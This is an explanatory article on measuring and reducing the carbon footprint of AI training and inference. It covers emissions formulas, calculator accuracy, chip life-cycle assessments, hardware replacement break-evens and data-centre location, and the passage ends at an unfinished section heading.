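# Choosing data centres and hardware to cut the carbon footprint of AI: chips, green grids, scheduling and sensitive data

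## How the carbon footprint of an AI job is calculated

The carbon footprint of an AI job is the greenhouse gas emitted as a result of running it. A job is a bounded piece of computing, such as training a model or running a trained one over a million documents. Much of the footprint usually comes from power stations that burn fuel to supply electricity for the chips and their cooling. These are the job's operational emissions. The rest, its embodied emissions, comes from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware and from constructing the building that houses it. Both are measured in grams or kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, usually over a hundred years.

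Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 17% more than the year before, and electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The world used 28,200 TWh in 2025, according to agency figures in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7%. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the agency's latest outlook is for data centres to use roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030 and for their carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70%. Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use in that forecast, which implies that the average kilowatt-hour will be somewhat cleaner. The agency expects large regional differences in 2030, with natural gas supplying about 60%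 of data-centre electricity in the United States and renewables supplying about 70% in the European Union.

Someone running an AI job may be able to choose the chip, the location and the time, all of which affect the job's carbon footprint. The chip is usually an accelerator, a processor built for parallel arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). The location might be a commercial cloud region or a university's shared cluster for researchers. The time matters because the mix of power stations feeding a grid changes as the wind drops or evening demand rises. Not everyone can choose all three. A hospital researcher working with patient records may have to use a particular building, and users of a university cluster are limited to the chips it has.

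How freely an operator can choose when to run a job depends on the kind of job. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers as it runs through data. It can take anything from minutes to months, but nobody is waiting for each step, so the operator can usually delay it, or save its state and resume later. Inference is the use of the finished model. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, so its work can't wait for cleaner electricity, but a lot of inference is less urgent. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EcoServe*, studied traces from two generative AI services at a major cloud provider and found that offline work, which runs in batches and usually has a 24-hour deadline, took up to 55% of serving capacity. The longest delay a job can tolerate is called its slack. A training run may have days of slack, and an offline batch may have most of a day.

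### From watts to kilograms

The calculation starts with the electricity the computing equipment uses. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a device drawing one kilowatt (kW) for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). For an AI job, the power figure has to include the accelerators and the rest of the server (the host), which has ordinary processors, memory, storage and fans.

Running a job on more chips uses more energy unless the running time falls in proportion, and often it does not. *Green Algorithms* (Lannelongue, Grealey and Inouye, 2021) applied its footprint method to published timings of a particle-physics simulation. Going from 15 processor cores to 60 only halved the running time, so emissions doubled, from 238 to 481 g.

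A data centre also uses electricity for cooling, power delivery and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead by dividing the facility's total energy use by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. At 1.2, each kilowatt-hour of computing takes 1.2 kWh from the grid. Lannelongue and colleagues cite a global average of 1.67 for 2019 and 1.10 for Google's data centres. Reported PUEs are somewhat unreliable because operators calculate them in different ways. Some publish a yearly average, others publish a best case from the winter, when cooling needs little power, and many don't justify their figure.

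Multiplying the energy used by the electricity's carbon intensity then gives the job's emissions. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh). CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the documentation of a widely used open-source calculator, lists 24 g/kWh for Vermont, 893 for West Virginia and 350 for the United States. Time of day can matter nearly as much as geography. Lannelongue and colleagues note that South Australia's intensity can swing between 112 and 592 g/kWh within one day, depending on how much coal power the state imports from neighbouring Victoria.

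PUE and carbon intensity are multiplied together, so an increase in one can cancel out a reduction in the other. Lannelongue and colleagues modelled the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' plan to move its supercomputing from Reading, England, to Bologna, Italy. The new building had a lower PUE (1.27 against 1.45), but Italy's carbon intensity was 33% higher than Britain's. Assuming the Bologna site would use the ordinary Italian grid mix, the estimated footprint of a day's forecasts rose from 299 to 350 kg.

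That leaves the embodied emissions, most of which occur before anyone switches the hardware on. Each job has to take a share of them. The usual rule, which Li and colleagues apply separately to the host and to the GPUs, is the job's running time divided by the hardware's lifetime. With the overhead term included, the whole footprint is:

emissions = (computing energy × PUE × carbon intensity) + (embodied emissions × job time ÷ hardware lifetime)

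The second half of the calculation, the job's share of manufacturing emissions, is less certain than the first. The machine's lifetime is a guess about when its owner will replace it. Dividing by calendar lifetime also assigns emissions to jobs only for the hours in which they run, so if a server sits idle for half its life, half of its manufacturing emissions are not assigned to any job. Dividing by the hours of actual use would double the share of every job on that server.

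### A worked example

For example, a training run might use 64 GPUs for ten days (240 hours), with each GPU drawing 1 kW, including its share of the host's power. That power draw is reasonable for the H100, a common AI chip from NVIDIA. The company's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* lists a typical power of 5,600 W for a baseboard with eight H100s, or 700 W per GPU, which leaves 300 W per GPU for the host.

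The computing energy is 64 × 1 kW × 240 hours, or 15,360 kWh. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, the job takes 18,432 kWh from the grid. The resulting emissions depend on the grid's carbon intensity. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (Bouza, Bugeau and Lannelongue, 2023) gives daily averages of 14 to 16 g/kWh in northern Sweden and 684 to 702 g/kWh in South Africa for two days in March 2023. Values of 16 and 700 g/kWh are therefore realistic extremes, and 193 g/kWh can represent a grid in between.

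The job's embodied emissions are its share of the emissions from making the hardware. NVIDIA estimates that making one baseboard emits 1,312 kg, so the eight baseboards the job needs account for 10,496 kg. The job uses them for 240 of the 43,800 hours in a five-year life, or about 0.55%, so its share is about 58 kg wherever it runs.

| Carbon intensity of the grid | Operational emissions | Embodied emissions | Embodied share of the total |
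|---|---|---|---|
| 16 g/kWh | 295 kg | 58 kg | 16% |
| 193 g/kWh | 3,560 kg | 58 kg | 1.6% |
| 700 g/kWh | 12,900 kg | 58 kg | 0.4% |

The same computation on the same chips emits about 44 times as much carbon from electricity use on the dirtiest grid as on the cleanest. Manufacturing accounts for a sixth of total emissions on the cleanest grid and almost none on the dirtiest.

The 58 kg is also too low, because NVIDIA's figure covers only the GPU baseboard, and only until it leaves the factory. It excludes delivery, disposal and the host server. Li and colleagues estimate that the host accounts for over half of the embodied emissions in the AI inference systems they modelled. If the same were true here, the job's embodied emissions would be more than 115 kg, which is over a quarter of the total on the cleanest grid but still around 1% on the dirtiest.

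A much smaller job shows the same pattern. *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* (Mozafari, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Montréal laboratory that spends 12 hours fine-tuning a language model (giving an existing model further training) on a single GPU. At 10 g/kWh, the 5 kWh of electricity emits 0.05 kg, and the hardware's share adds 0.02 kg. Hardware therefore accounts for somewhat under a third of the total, which is large but not dominant, although the paper calls the hardware footprint dominant where power is renewable.

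### Which electricity counts

All the carbon intensities so far are averages. Average carbon intensity is the emissions from all generation on a grid at a given time, divided by the electricity generated. Marginal carbon intensity is the change in the grid's emissions when demand rises or falls by one unit, and it depends on which power station adjusts its output in response.

Suppose a grid gets 80% of its electricity from hydropower and 20% from natural gas. CodeCarbon's table of fuels lists hydropower at 26 g/kWh and gas at 743 g/kWh, so the average intensity is 169 g/kWh. If the hydropower plants are already at full output when the 64-GPU job starts, the extra electricity comes from burning more gas, and the marginal intensity is 743 g/kWh. The job's operational footprint is 3,120 kg using the average intensity and 13,700 kg using the marginal intensity. Lannelongue and colleagues point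 out that the marginal figure varies by the hour and is often impractical to estimate accurately at scale, and their calculator uses averages. Researchers disagree about which figure should guide decisions to move work.

Companies can report emissions from the electricity they buy in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the mix of the local grid, while market-based accounting uses the clean power that the company has contracted for. If the data centre on the 700 g/kWh grid has contracts with wind farms that cover its whole annual consumption, the example job has operational emissions of 12,900 kg on a location basis and roughly zero on a market basis, although its physical electricity supply is the same. Comparing two companies' footprints therefore requires knowing which method each of them used.

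### How calculators fill in the terms

Few people who run AI jobs have a power meter on the machine or know the building's PUE, so carbon calculators use data sheets, software readings and default values instead.

Green Algorithms, the tool that Lannelongue and colleagues built, is a web form. The user enters the running time, the type and number of processors, the memory and the location, and the tool computes:

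energy = time × (cores × power per core × usage + memory × power per gigabyte) × PUE

Power per core comes from the manufacturer's thermal design power (TDP), the heat that the cooling system has to remove in regular use. TDP is usually a fair estimate of electricity draw, but real consumption can reach double the TDP when the processor uses hyperthreading, which runs two streams of work on one core. Memory adds 0.3725 W for each gigabyte that the user requests, whether or not the job uses it. If the user does not know how busy the processors were, the form uses a figure of 100%. In their own estimates, Lannelongue and colleagues used the world average PUE of 1.67 and carbon intensity of 475 g/kWh wherever the site was unspecified. The method leaves out storage and all embodied emissions.

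Green Algorithms multiplies the footprint of a single run by the number of runs, because people usually repeat a computation as they test settings and fix mistakes. This multiplier does not depend on the hardware and can outweigh every other term. Lannelongue and colleagues estimated that one training run of BERT, an early language model from Google, had a carbon footprint of 754 kg on 64 GPUs over 79 hours. With a hundred runs to tune the settings, a number they consider conservative, the footprint is 75 tonnes.

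CodeCarbon is a software library that runs alongside the job and samples power every 15 seconds. It reads GPU power directly from NVIDIA and AMD devices, and measures the main processor's power using hardware energy counters if it can access them. Often it cannot, because on Linux only administrators can read these counters by default, and most containers and virtual machines do not have them, according to CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The library then estimates the processor's power from its TDP and load. It nearly always estimates memory power too, based on a guess at the number of memory modules.

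Energy use is harder to measure on shared research clusters. Bouza and colleagues found that a user who reserves only part of a server on Grid5000, a French research cluster, lacks the privileges to read the energy counters. If several people share a GPU, CodeCarbon attributes all of the GPU's energy use to each run it tracks.

CodeCarbon's defaults can cause larger errors than its power readings. Unless the user sets another value, the PUE is 1.0, which assumes that cooling uses no energy. For carbon intensity, the library uses live grid data only if the user has registered for them. Otherwise it falls back on regional or national figures, and finally on the world average of 475 g/kWh. The output file doesn't show which of these it used. If the 64-GPU job ran on the 16 g/kWh grid and the library used the world average, it would report about 7,300 kg instead of the true operational figure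 of 295 kg. On the 700 g/kWh grid, the same 7,300 kg would be little more than half the true figure.

CodeCarbon's national values for most countries are life-cycle figures, which include the emissions from building power plants and supplying their fuel, but its values for Chinese provinces come from official factors that count only carbon dioxide. Comparing Yunnan, at 133 g/kWh, with a European country therefore makes Yunnan's electricity look slightly cleaner than it is.

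Several researchers have checked these tools' energy estimates against meters. Bouza and colleagues trained an image-cleaning model for two hours on a server with eight GPUs, and a wattmeter recorded 2.10 kWh. CodeCarbon estimated 1.69 kWh for the whole machine and Green Algorithms estimated 1.15 kWh, before any allowance for PUE. The seven tools they tried gave estimates from 0.5 to 4.80 kWh, partly because some tools cover the whole machine and others only the job's own process. None of the seven counted embodied emissions. CodeCarbon's modelling of memory and processors has since been revised, so its 2023 result may not apply to the current version.

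Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, used a cheaper setup: a household energy meter between the wall socket and a workstation, with a camera recording its display. He ran 50 vision and language models. CodeCarbon's readings were consistently lower than the meter's, because software cannot measure losses in the power supply or the power drawn by fans and other parts. He also tested a fixed estimate like the one used by an older tool, the ML Emissions Calculator. It was too high for small models and too low for large ones. The model that drew the most power used 534 W, compared with the estimate of 300 W. Errors with both approaches reached 40%, but this figure may not hold for data centres because he tested only inference on a single workstation.

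People who use a model over the internet cannot measure the energy used by the hardware that runs it. EcoLogits instead estimates that energy from the model's size and the length of its output. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared EcoLogits with CodeCarbon over 31 runs of four openly available models. The median ratio of the energy measured by CodeCarbon to the EcoLogits estimate was 0.9. This is encouraging, but Fischer found that CodeCarbon's readings are too low. EcoLogits also needs the model's number of parameters, which developers of leading commercial models generally do not disclose.

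Some newer calculators include embodied emissions. Cloud Carbon Footprint, which works from a customer's cloud usage records, estimates the emissions from manufacturing the servers, though its developers say they cannot guarantee the accuracy of their figures. The calculator that Mozafari and colleagues built spreads embodied emissions over the hardware's lifetime and can fetch hourly carbon intensities. However, in their example of a month's work on a university's eight-GPU server, they leave out embodied emissions and multiply 1,900 kWh by a PUE of 1.4 and a carbon intensity of 250 g/kWh to get 665 kg.

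An energy error of 40% cannot reverse a comparison between grids at 16 and 700 g/kWh, provided that the calculator has the right grid, but it can easily reverse one between two chips or similar sites whose footprints differ by a fifth. Using the same tool for both options does not fully cancel the errors, because in Fischer's tests they tended to grow with the size of the model and were larger on ordinary processors than on GPUs. Comparing options with such similar footprints requires meter readings from the machines themselves.

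## Choosing the chip: life-cycle assessments

A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. For an AI chip, this means mining and refining the materials, making the chip and its memory, assembling and shipping the machine, running it for years and scrapping it. A cradle-to-grave assessment covers all these stages, while a cradle-to-gate assessment stops when the product leaves the factory. The assessor also has to decide whether the product is a single GPU, a GPU with its share of a server, or a GPU with its share of a whole cluster, and embodied emissions can differ several-fold between them.

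### Google's assessment of its TPUs

Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), who all work at Google, assessed five of the company's TPUs in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, using data that outsiders lack. For embodied emissions, they combined Google's chip designs and suppliers' data with a detailed model of a semiconductor factory. For operational emissions, they used a month of power readings, taken every five minutes, from machines across Google's data centres. They assumed a six-year life and a PUE of 1.10.

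This assessment examines one machine, a host server with four or eight TPUs, and gives results per chip. The results include a share of the data centre's construction but leave out racks, network equipment and separate storage servers. They also exclude losses on power lines and the emissions from building power stations, which makes the operational figures somewhat low.

To compare chips of different speeds, Schneider and colleagues introduced compute carbon intensity (CCI), the operational plus embodied emissions per floating-point operation that the chip actually performs. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and CCI is measured in grams of CO2e per 10¹⁸ operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Doing that many operations would emit about 107 tonnes of CO2e on TPU v4s, which have a market-based CCI of 342, and 89 tonnes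 on v5ps, which have a CCI of 283.

Google's electricity had an average carbon intensity of 366 g/kWh in 2023 on a location basis, and 135 g/kWh on a market basis. The table gives results on both bases. The v4i, v5e and v6e are versatile chips for training and inference, while the v4 and v5p are more powerful and designed for fast training.

| TPU (year deployed) | Embodied emissions per chip | Operational emissions, location-based | Operational emissions, market-based | Energy per 10¹⁸ operations | CCI, location-based | CCI, market-based |
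|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i (2020) | 386 kg | 3,137 kg | 1,166 kg | 2.53 kWh | 1,043 g | 460 g |
| v5e (2023) | 402 kg | 3,104 kg | 1,154 kg | 2.16 kWh | 896 g | 398 g |
| v6e (2024) | 692 kg | 5,759 kg | 2,141 kg | 0.86 kWh | 354 g | 156 g |
| v4 (2020) | 693 kg | 6,187 kg | 2,301 kg | 1.93 kWh | 788 g | 342 g |
| v5p (2023) | 1,101 kg | 11,532 kg | 4,288 kg | 1.65 kWh | 663 g | 283 g |

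Running each chip produces about 90% of its lifetime emissions under location-based accounting and about three-quarters under market-based accounting. Making newer chips causes more emissions, mainly because they and their hosts have more memory. But newer chips are so much faster that embodied emissions per operation still fell with each generation.

Older chips also tend to have a lower duty cycle, the fraction of time a chip is in use, which worsens their CCI for reasons mostly unrelated to the hardware. Schneider and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the readings so that the chips in each class had the same average duty cycle. The correction reduced the v5p's improvement over the v4 from 24% to 16%.

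The TPUs' thermal design power is two to six times their average measured power draw, so a calculator that estimates energy from thermal design power, as Green Algorithms does, would greatly overstate their consumption.

### How utilisation changes the result

*AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) repeated the measurements in January 2026 and added Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. Ironwood's market-based CCI was about 3.7 times better than the v5p's. The v5e and v6e had also improved since October 2024. The v5e's CCI fell 43%, from 398 to 228 g, as its average utilisation rose 72%.

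Higher utilisation is enough to explain nearly all of that fall. If a machine's emissions stay the same while it performs 72% more operations, its emissions per operation drop by 42%. The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 figures use Google's carbon intensity for 2024, while the earlier ones use 2023's. Even so, using the same chips more brought a far larger improvement than the 14% Google gained by moving from the v4i to the v5e.

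Schneider and colleagues cite an estimate that an idle machine still draws around 60% of its average power. An operator with a half-empty cluster may therefore save more by filling it than by buying newer chips, provided the extra work would otherwise have needed machines elsewhere.

Memory use can be a misleading measure of how busy a cluster is. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) cites a finding that more than half of GPU jobs on Perlmutter, an American research supercomputer, use a quarter or less of the available GPU memory, but notes that those jobs could still be keeping the processors busy.

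### NVIDIA's GPUs

NVIDIA's published footprints are cradle-to-gate. Its summary for the B200, the successor to the H100, gives 2,274 kg for a baseboard with eight GPUs, or 284 kg per GPU. The baseboard figure is 73% higher than the H100's. Memory accounts for about 60% of the increase, since each B200 has 180 GB, up from 80 GB in the H100.

Independent researchers have found a similar trend. In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) estimated manufacturing emissions for 174 NVIDIA workstation cards released since 2013, which rose from around 50 kg per card to around 200 kg for recent models. Their model gives 225 kg for an H100, compared with NVIDIA's figure of 164 kg. However, the 225 kg corresponds to a card with 96 GB of memory, and the model would give about 197 kg for the 80 GB version that NVIDIA assessed.

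These figures are for the GPU, which is only part of what an operator buys. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers Jean Zay, a French supercomputer with four H100s in each server. It adds 1,400 kg for the host, or 350 kg per GPU, to NVIDIA's 164 kg, for a total of 514 kg per GPU. *Green500* (2026) also counts the network, storage, administration servers and spare parts of an H100 cluster called Kuma. The total is 387 tonnes, or about 1,200 kg per GPU, seven times NVIDIA's figure.

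With the wider boundary, embodied emissions can exceed those from electricity. Over a six-year life of constant use, Kuma's embodied emissions come to 23 g per GPU-hour. At that rate, the ten-day training run on 64 GPUs in the earlier worked example would have embodied emissions of 353 kg, compared with 58 kg using NVIDIA's figure. That is more than the 295 kg from electricity on the grid at 16 g/kWh, but still under 3% of the total on the grid at 700 g/kWh.

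### Metals and toxicity in the A100

For *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took apart an A100, the H100's predecessor, to find out what it contains without relying on NVIDIA. They used hot sulphuric acid to expose the silicon inside some components and analysed which chemical elements the parts contained. They then estimated 16 kinds of environmental damage over the card's life. Manufacturing emits 127.6 kg, and air freight and disposal bring the embodied total to 141 kg.

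They assumed that the card runs at full power for three years on the French grid, which is mostly nuclear. Even on that grid, electricity use accounts for 87% of the card's carbon footprint. The paper's abstract gives 96% for BLOOM, a language model trained in France, but its detailed results are 38.9 tonnes from electricity and 5.8 tonnes embodied, so the share from electricity is also 87%. None of these figures includes the host server.

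Manufacturing, however, causes 85% of the card's lifetime depletion of minerals and metals and 99% of its lifetime cancer-related toxicity. Much of this comes from the heatsink, a block of metal that carries heat away from the chip and is 98% copper. The heatsink causes less than 4% of the card's manufacturing emissions but 80% of the mineral and metal depletion from manufacturing.

Running the card on cleaner electricity barely reduces this kind of damage, but spreading the damage over a longer working life helps. When Falk and colleagues cut the assumed life from three years to one, the effects that come mainly from manufacturing roughly tripled per hour of use. They also warn that heavy use can shorten a GPU's life through heat stress, so high utilisation and a long life may conflict.

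### When replacing a working chip saves carbon

The emissions from making an existing chip have already happened, so they should not affect the decision to replace it. What matters is whether the new chip saves enough electricity to make up for its own embodied emissions:

break-even carbon intensity = new chip's embodied emissions ÷ electricity saved over its life

Replacement reduces emissions on grids above the break-even figure and increases them on grids below it.

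Schneider and colleagues' figures imply a break-even of about 207 g/kWh for a v5p that replaces v4s. The v5p uses 0.28 kWh less per 10¹⁸ operations. It performs about 19,000 × 10¹⁸ operations in six years (its lifetime emissions divided by its emissions per operation), so it saves about 5,300 kWh. Dividing its embodied emissions of 1,101 kg by that saving gives the break-even.

Huang and Patterson give location-based operational emissions of 195 g per 10¹⁸ operations for Ironwood and 712 g for the v5p, a saving of 517 g. Embodied emissions are 8% of Ironwood's total, or about 17 g. The saving assumes Google's average carbon intensity for 2024. If that was close to the 2023 value of 366 g/kWh, Ironwood uses about 1.4 kWh less electricity per 10¹⁸ operations, and the operational saving exceeds the embodied emissions on any grid above about 12 g/kWh.

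The table shows how long the electricity savings take to repay the new chip's embodied emissions on the three grids from the worked example.

| Carbon intensity of the grid | v5p replacing v4s | Ironwood replacing v5ps |
|---|---|---|
| 16 g/kWh | 78 years | 4.5 years |
| 193 g/kWh | 6.4 years | 4.5 months |
| 700 g/kWh | 1.8 years | 5 weeks |

On almost any grid, Ironwood saves more carbon over its six-year life than was emitted in making it, though Montréal's grid, at 10 g/kWh, would be an exception. The v5p does so only where electricity is fairly carbon-intensive. An operator with v4s on a clean grid would have done better to keep them until a chip like Ironwood arrived.

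Several assumptions lie behind these results:

- The old chips would have kept working for another six years.
- The new chip takes over existing work. A v5p does as much as 2.2 v4s, so the operator has to switch off about two v4s for each one it installs.
- The old chips go out of use. If someone else runs them on additional work, the saving disappears.
- The grid's carbon intensity stays the same. If it falls, the savings shrink and the break-even rises.
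- Both chips are as busy as they are in Google's fleet.

The v5p result is sensitive to the inputs. If the new chip goes into an existing building, leaving out the 218 kg for construction is reasonable and lowers the break-even to 166 g/kWh. *Measured from the feed* (2026) puts the uncertainty in embodied figures for the H100 and B200 at a factor of two or more, because two standard databases disagree by that much. Doubling the v5p's embodied emissions would raise its break-even to 414 g/kWh. Huang and Patterson's newer measurements show a smaller gap between the v4 and v5p, at 793 and 712 g, which would put the break-even near 260 g/kWh if embodied emissions per operation are unchanged.

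Accounting rules can also reverse the decision. Replacing v4s with a v5p saves carbon at Google's location-based average of 366 g/kWh, but not at its market-based average of 135 g/kWh. Schneider and colleagues also calculate a stricter average, which counts clean power only if it is generated on the same grid and in the same hour as the data centre uses it. At that average, 212 g/kWh, replacement almost exactly breaks even.

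A rougher calculation compares NVIDIA's B200 and H100 chips. NVIDIA lists the B200's throughput in a 16-bit number format as 2.3 times the H100's. The B200 draws up to 1,000 W and the H100 up to 700 W. H100s would need 1,610 W to match one B200, so the B200 saves 610 W, or about 32,000 kWh over six years of continuous use. The break-even is then about 9 g/kWh for the GPU alone, and about 20 g/kWh with a new host like Jean Zay's. Real GPUs are sometimes idle and rarely reach their peak speed, so the true break-evens are higher, but replacing H100s probably still saves carbon on most grids if the new GPUs are busy.

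### How reliable are the gains per operation?

Google and NVIDIA assess their own chips and have an interest in the results. Outsiders can partly check the embodied emissions. Estimates for whole GPUs are fairly close, but estimates for their components differ more. NVIDIA's H100 summary implies 0.85 kg of emissions per gigabyte of GPU memory, while Morand and colleagues' model uses 1.84 kg and Li and colleagues' *EcoServe* uses 0.24 to 0.28 kg. Outsiders cannot check Google's CCI, because it depends on internal records of power and arithmetic.

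Companies also count operations differently. NVIDIA reports that embodied emissions fell from 0.66 g per 10¹⁸ operations for the H100 to 0.50 g for the B200. Google's figures for embodied emissions alone are 38 to 114 g, around a hundred times higher. Most of the gap comes from how each company counts operations. NVIDIA's numbers match what each baseboard would achieve by running nonstop at its maximum advertised speed for four years. That speed assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the arithmetic involving zeros. Google counts only the operations its chips actually perform, and the v5p averages about 22% of its peak speed. NVIDIA's figures are useful for comparing its own two products, but they are a poor guide to emissions from real work.

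CCI's own weakness is that it treats all operations as equally useful. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, though it takes less energy and is less precise. Huang and Patterson list the spread of 8-bit arithmetic among the reasons for the recent gains. If a model works equally well with 8-bit numbers, the saving is real, but it comes partly from the software.

Schneider and colleagues ran the same two training jobs on v5e and v6e chips. Across Google's fleet, the v6e's CCI was 61% lower than the v5e's, but in the test its emissions per training step were 39% lower in one job and 27% lower in the other. In the second job, its CCI was 43% lower, which implies that it performed about 29% more operations per step. Someone choosing a chip should therefore expect a smaller saving than the CCI figures suggest, and should measure emissions per finished job where possible.

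### Keeping older chips for inference

Some jobs gain so little from a newer chip that an older one is the better choice. A language model first processes the prompt, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and spends most of that time moving data from memory.

Li and colleagues compared the A100 and H100 on both tasks, using Google's openly available Gemma 27B model. For processing prompts, the A100 was preferable when prompts were short and batches small, and the H100 when they were larger. For generating tokens, the A100 had lower emissions throughout, because much of the H100's capacity went unused. An operator that owns both could use its A100s for generation and its H100s for long prompts.

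Li and colleagues' scheduling system, EcoServe, assigns requests to chips in this way. In simulations with grids at 17, 261 and 501 g/kWh, it cut emissions by an average of 26.5% compared with Splitwise, an earlier system that also divides the two tasks between machines. EcoServe can also run offline work on the host's ordinary processors, which are mostly idle during inference. This cut emissions by up to 25%, but these processors are generally less energy-efficient than GPUs, so the method suits clean grids best. With all its methods combined, EcoServe emitted up to 47% less than a system designed for speed.

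Li and colleagues also propose keeping host servers for nine years while replacing GPUs every three, because GPUs become more efficient quickly and hosts do not. They estimate that this would cut emissions by about 16% over ten years, compared with replacing everything every four years. Their evidence suggests that old hosts would be reliable enough, since a processor at 20% utilisation ages by only 0.8 years in five years of service.

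The estimate assumes that a host has embodied emissions of 800 kg and a GPU 120 kg. The hosts in Jean Zay's servers also have larger embodied emissions than the GPUs, unlike those in Google's machines. Making and shipping a v5p TPU emits 585 kg, and its share of the host adds 299 kg. With those figures, the nine-and-three-year schedule would increase embodied emissions by about 3%, and any benefit would have to come from more efficient chips. Old hosts may also have too little memory for new accelerators. Google tripled the host's memory between the v5e and v6e to support training large language models.

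*DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a 70-billion-parameter language model on discarded GPUs that cost $60 each. It leaves out their manufacturing emissions because these have already occurred, which is right for hardware that would otherwise be scrapped. But old GPUs use more electricity than new ones for many jobs, so the case for reusing them is strongest on a very clean grid.

### Rising total emissions

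More efficient chips reduce total emissions only if computing grows more slowly than efficiency improves, which has not happened at Google. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025 and its emissions by 18%, the largest annual increase it has reported. The main cause was the manufacture of AI hardware.

Google's supply-chain emissions rose by 25% while its operational emissions fell by 2%, according to figures from the same environmental report published by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Google attributes the rise to the scale of its construction and to a shortage of carbon-free electricity in the Asia-Pacific region, where much of the hardware is made. ESG Dive reports that Google uses clean-energy credits to cover part of its suppliers' electricity, so the reported total may understate the physical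 emissions.

The fall in operational emissions also depends on market-based accounting. According to Google's audited figures for 2025, its purchased electricity produced 15.1 million tonnes of emissions on a location basis and 2.8 million tonnes on a market basis. Counting clean-power contracts therefore cuts the reported total by about four-fifths. The contracts may well help to build new wind and solar farms, but the 2% fall does not mean that the power stations supplying Google's data centres emitted less.

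Manufacturing makes up a much larger part of Google's totals than of the TPU study's, partly because company reports and life-cycle assessments count it differently. A life-cycle assessment spreads a machine's embodied emissions over six years. A company's annual inventory counts them all in the year of purchase, so they jump when the company buys a lot of hardware. The life-cycle figure is better for choosing between chips, while the inventory is closer to what enters the atmosphere that year.

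Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) states that efficient hardware, better software and clean energy together avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. Google calculates this by comparing its actual emissions with those in a scenario where it took no action. If that scenario has the same amount of computing on less efficient machines, it is unrealistic, because the electricity and hardware would have cost far more, so Google would probably have done less computing.

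The growth extends well beyond Google. Morand and colleagues used sales estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found that NVIDIA's sales of AI cards rose from around 200,000 in the first quarter of 2022 to more than a million per quarter by the end of 2024. They estimate that making the cards sold in the year to September 2024 emitted about 700,000 tonnes (range 430,000 to 1.07 million).

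## Choosing the place: comparisons of jobs and surveys of data centres

Moving a job to another data centre changes two terms in its footprint, the grid's carbon intensity and the building's PUE. Carbon intensity varies much more than PUE. In the worked example, the highest-carbon grid emits 44 times as much per kilowatt-hour as the lowest, whereas an ordinary data centre rarely needs twice as much electricity as an efficient one for the same computing.

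### The same job in different places

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Google, estimated that emissions from the same electricity use varied by a factor of five to ten with location, even within one country and one company, because the share of carbon-free power differed. They also estimated that cloud data centres were 1.4 to 2 times as energy-efficient as typical ones.

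Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, compared 16 regions of Microsoft's cloud. They recorded the electricity eight GPUs used while training BERT for 36 hours, then calculated the emissions that using it would have caused in each region. Emissions were 22 to 28 kg in the central United States or Germany, depending on the time of year, and less than half as much in Norway or France.

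This comparison isolates the effect of the grid because the energy reading was the same everywhere. Norway runs mostly on hydropower and France mostly on nuclear power, so average carbon intensities would suggest a larger gap. Dodge and colleagues used marginal intensities, which can be high even where the average is low.

An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer on a clean grid. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) multiplied about 1.08 million GPU-hours by the chip's thermal design power of 400 W to get 433 MWh. At 57 g of CO2e per kWh, that electricity emitted 24.7 tonnes of CO2e.

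They also measured how much power the machine drew in different states. Active computing accounted for 54.5% of the electricity, servers that were on but idle for 32%, and infrastructure such as cooling and networking for 13.5%. Idle power added 14.6 tonnes to BLOOM's footprint and embodied emissions added 11.2 tonnes, bringing the total to 50.5 tonnes. An estimate based only on the active chips would have missed about half of the footprint.

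GPT-3 is almost the same size as BLOOM. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training it took 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes, at 429 g/kWh. BLOOM's active computing, with a PUE of 1.2, took about 520 MWh and emitted just under 30 tonnes. GPT-3's footprint on this basis was nearly 19 times as large, because it used 2.5 times as much electricity from a grid that was 7.5 times as carbon-intensive. On BLOOM's grid, GPT-3 would have emitted about 73 tonnes. GPT-3 used more electricity because it ran on an older generation of chips, not because of its location.

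More recent figures cover whole regions. *Climate Divide Data Centers*, from the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, gives a European average of 263 g for each kilowatt-hour that the computing equipment uses. This measure, carbon usage effectiveness, is the building's PUE multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity. The 64-GPU training run in the worked example would emit about 4.0 tonnes in an average European data centre. The institute's figures for the United States and China are higher.

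### Separating the grid from the building

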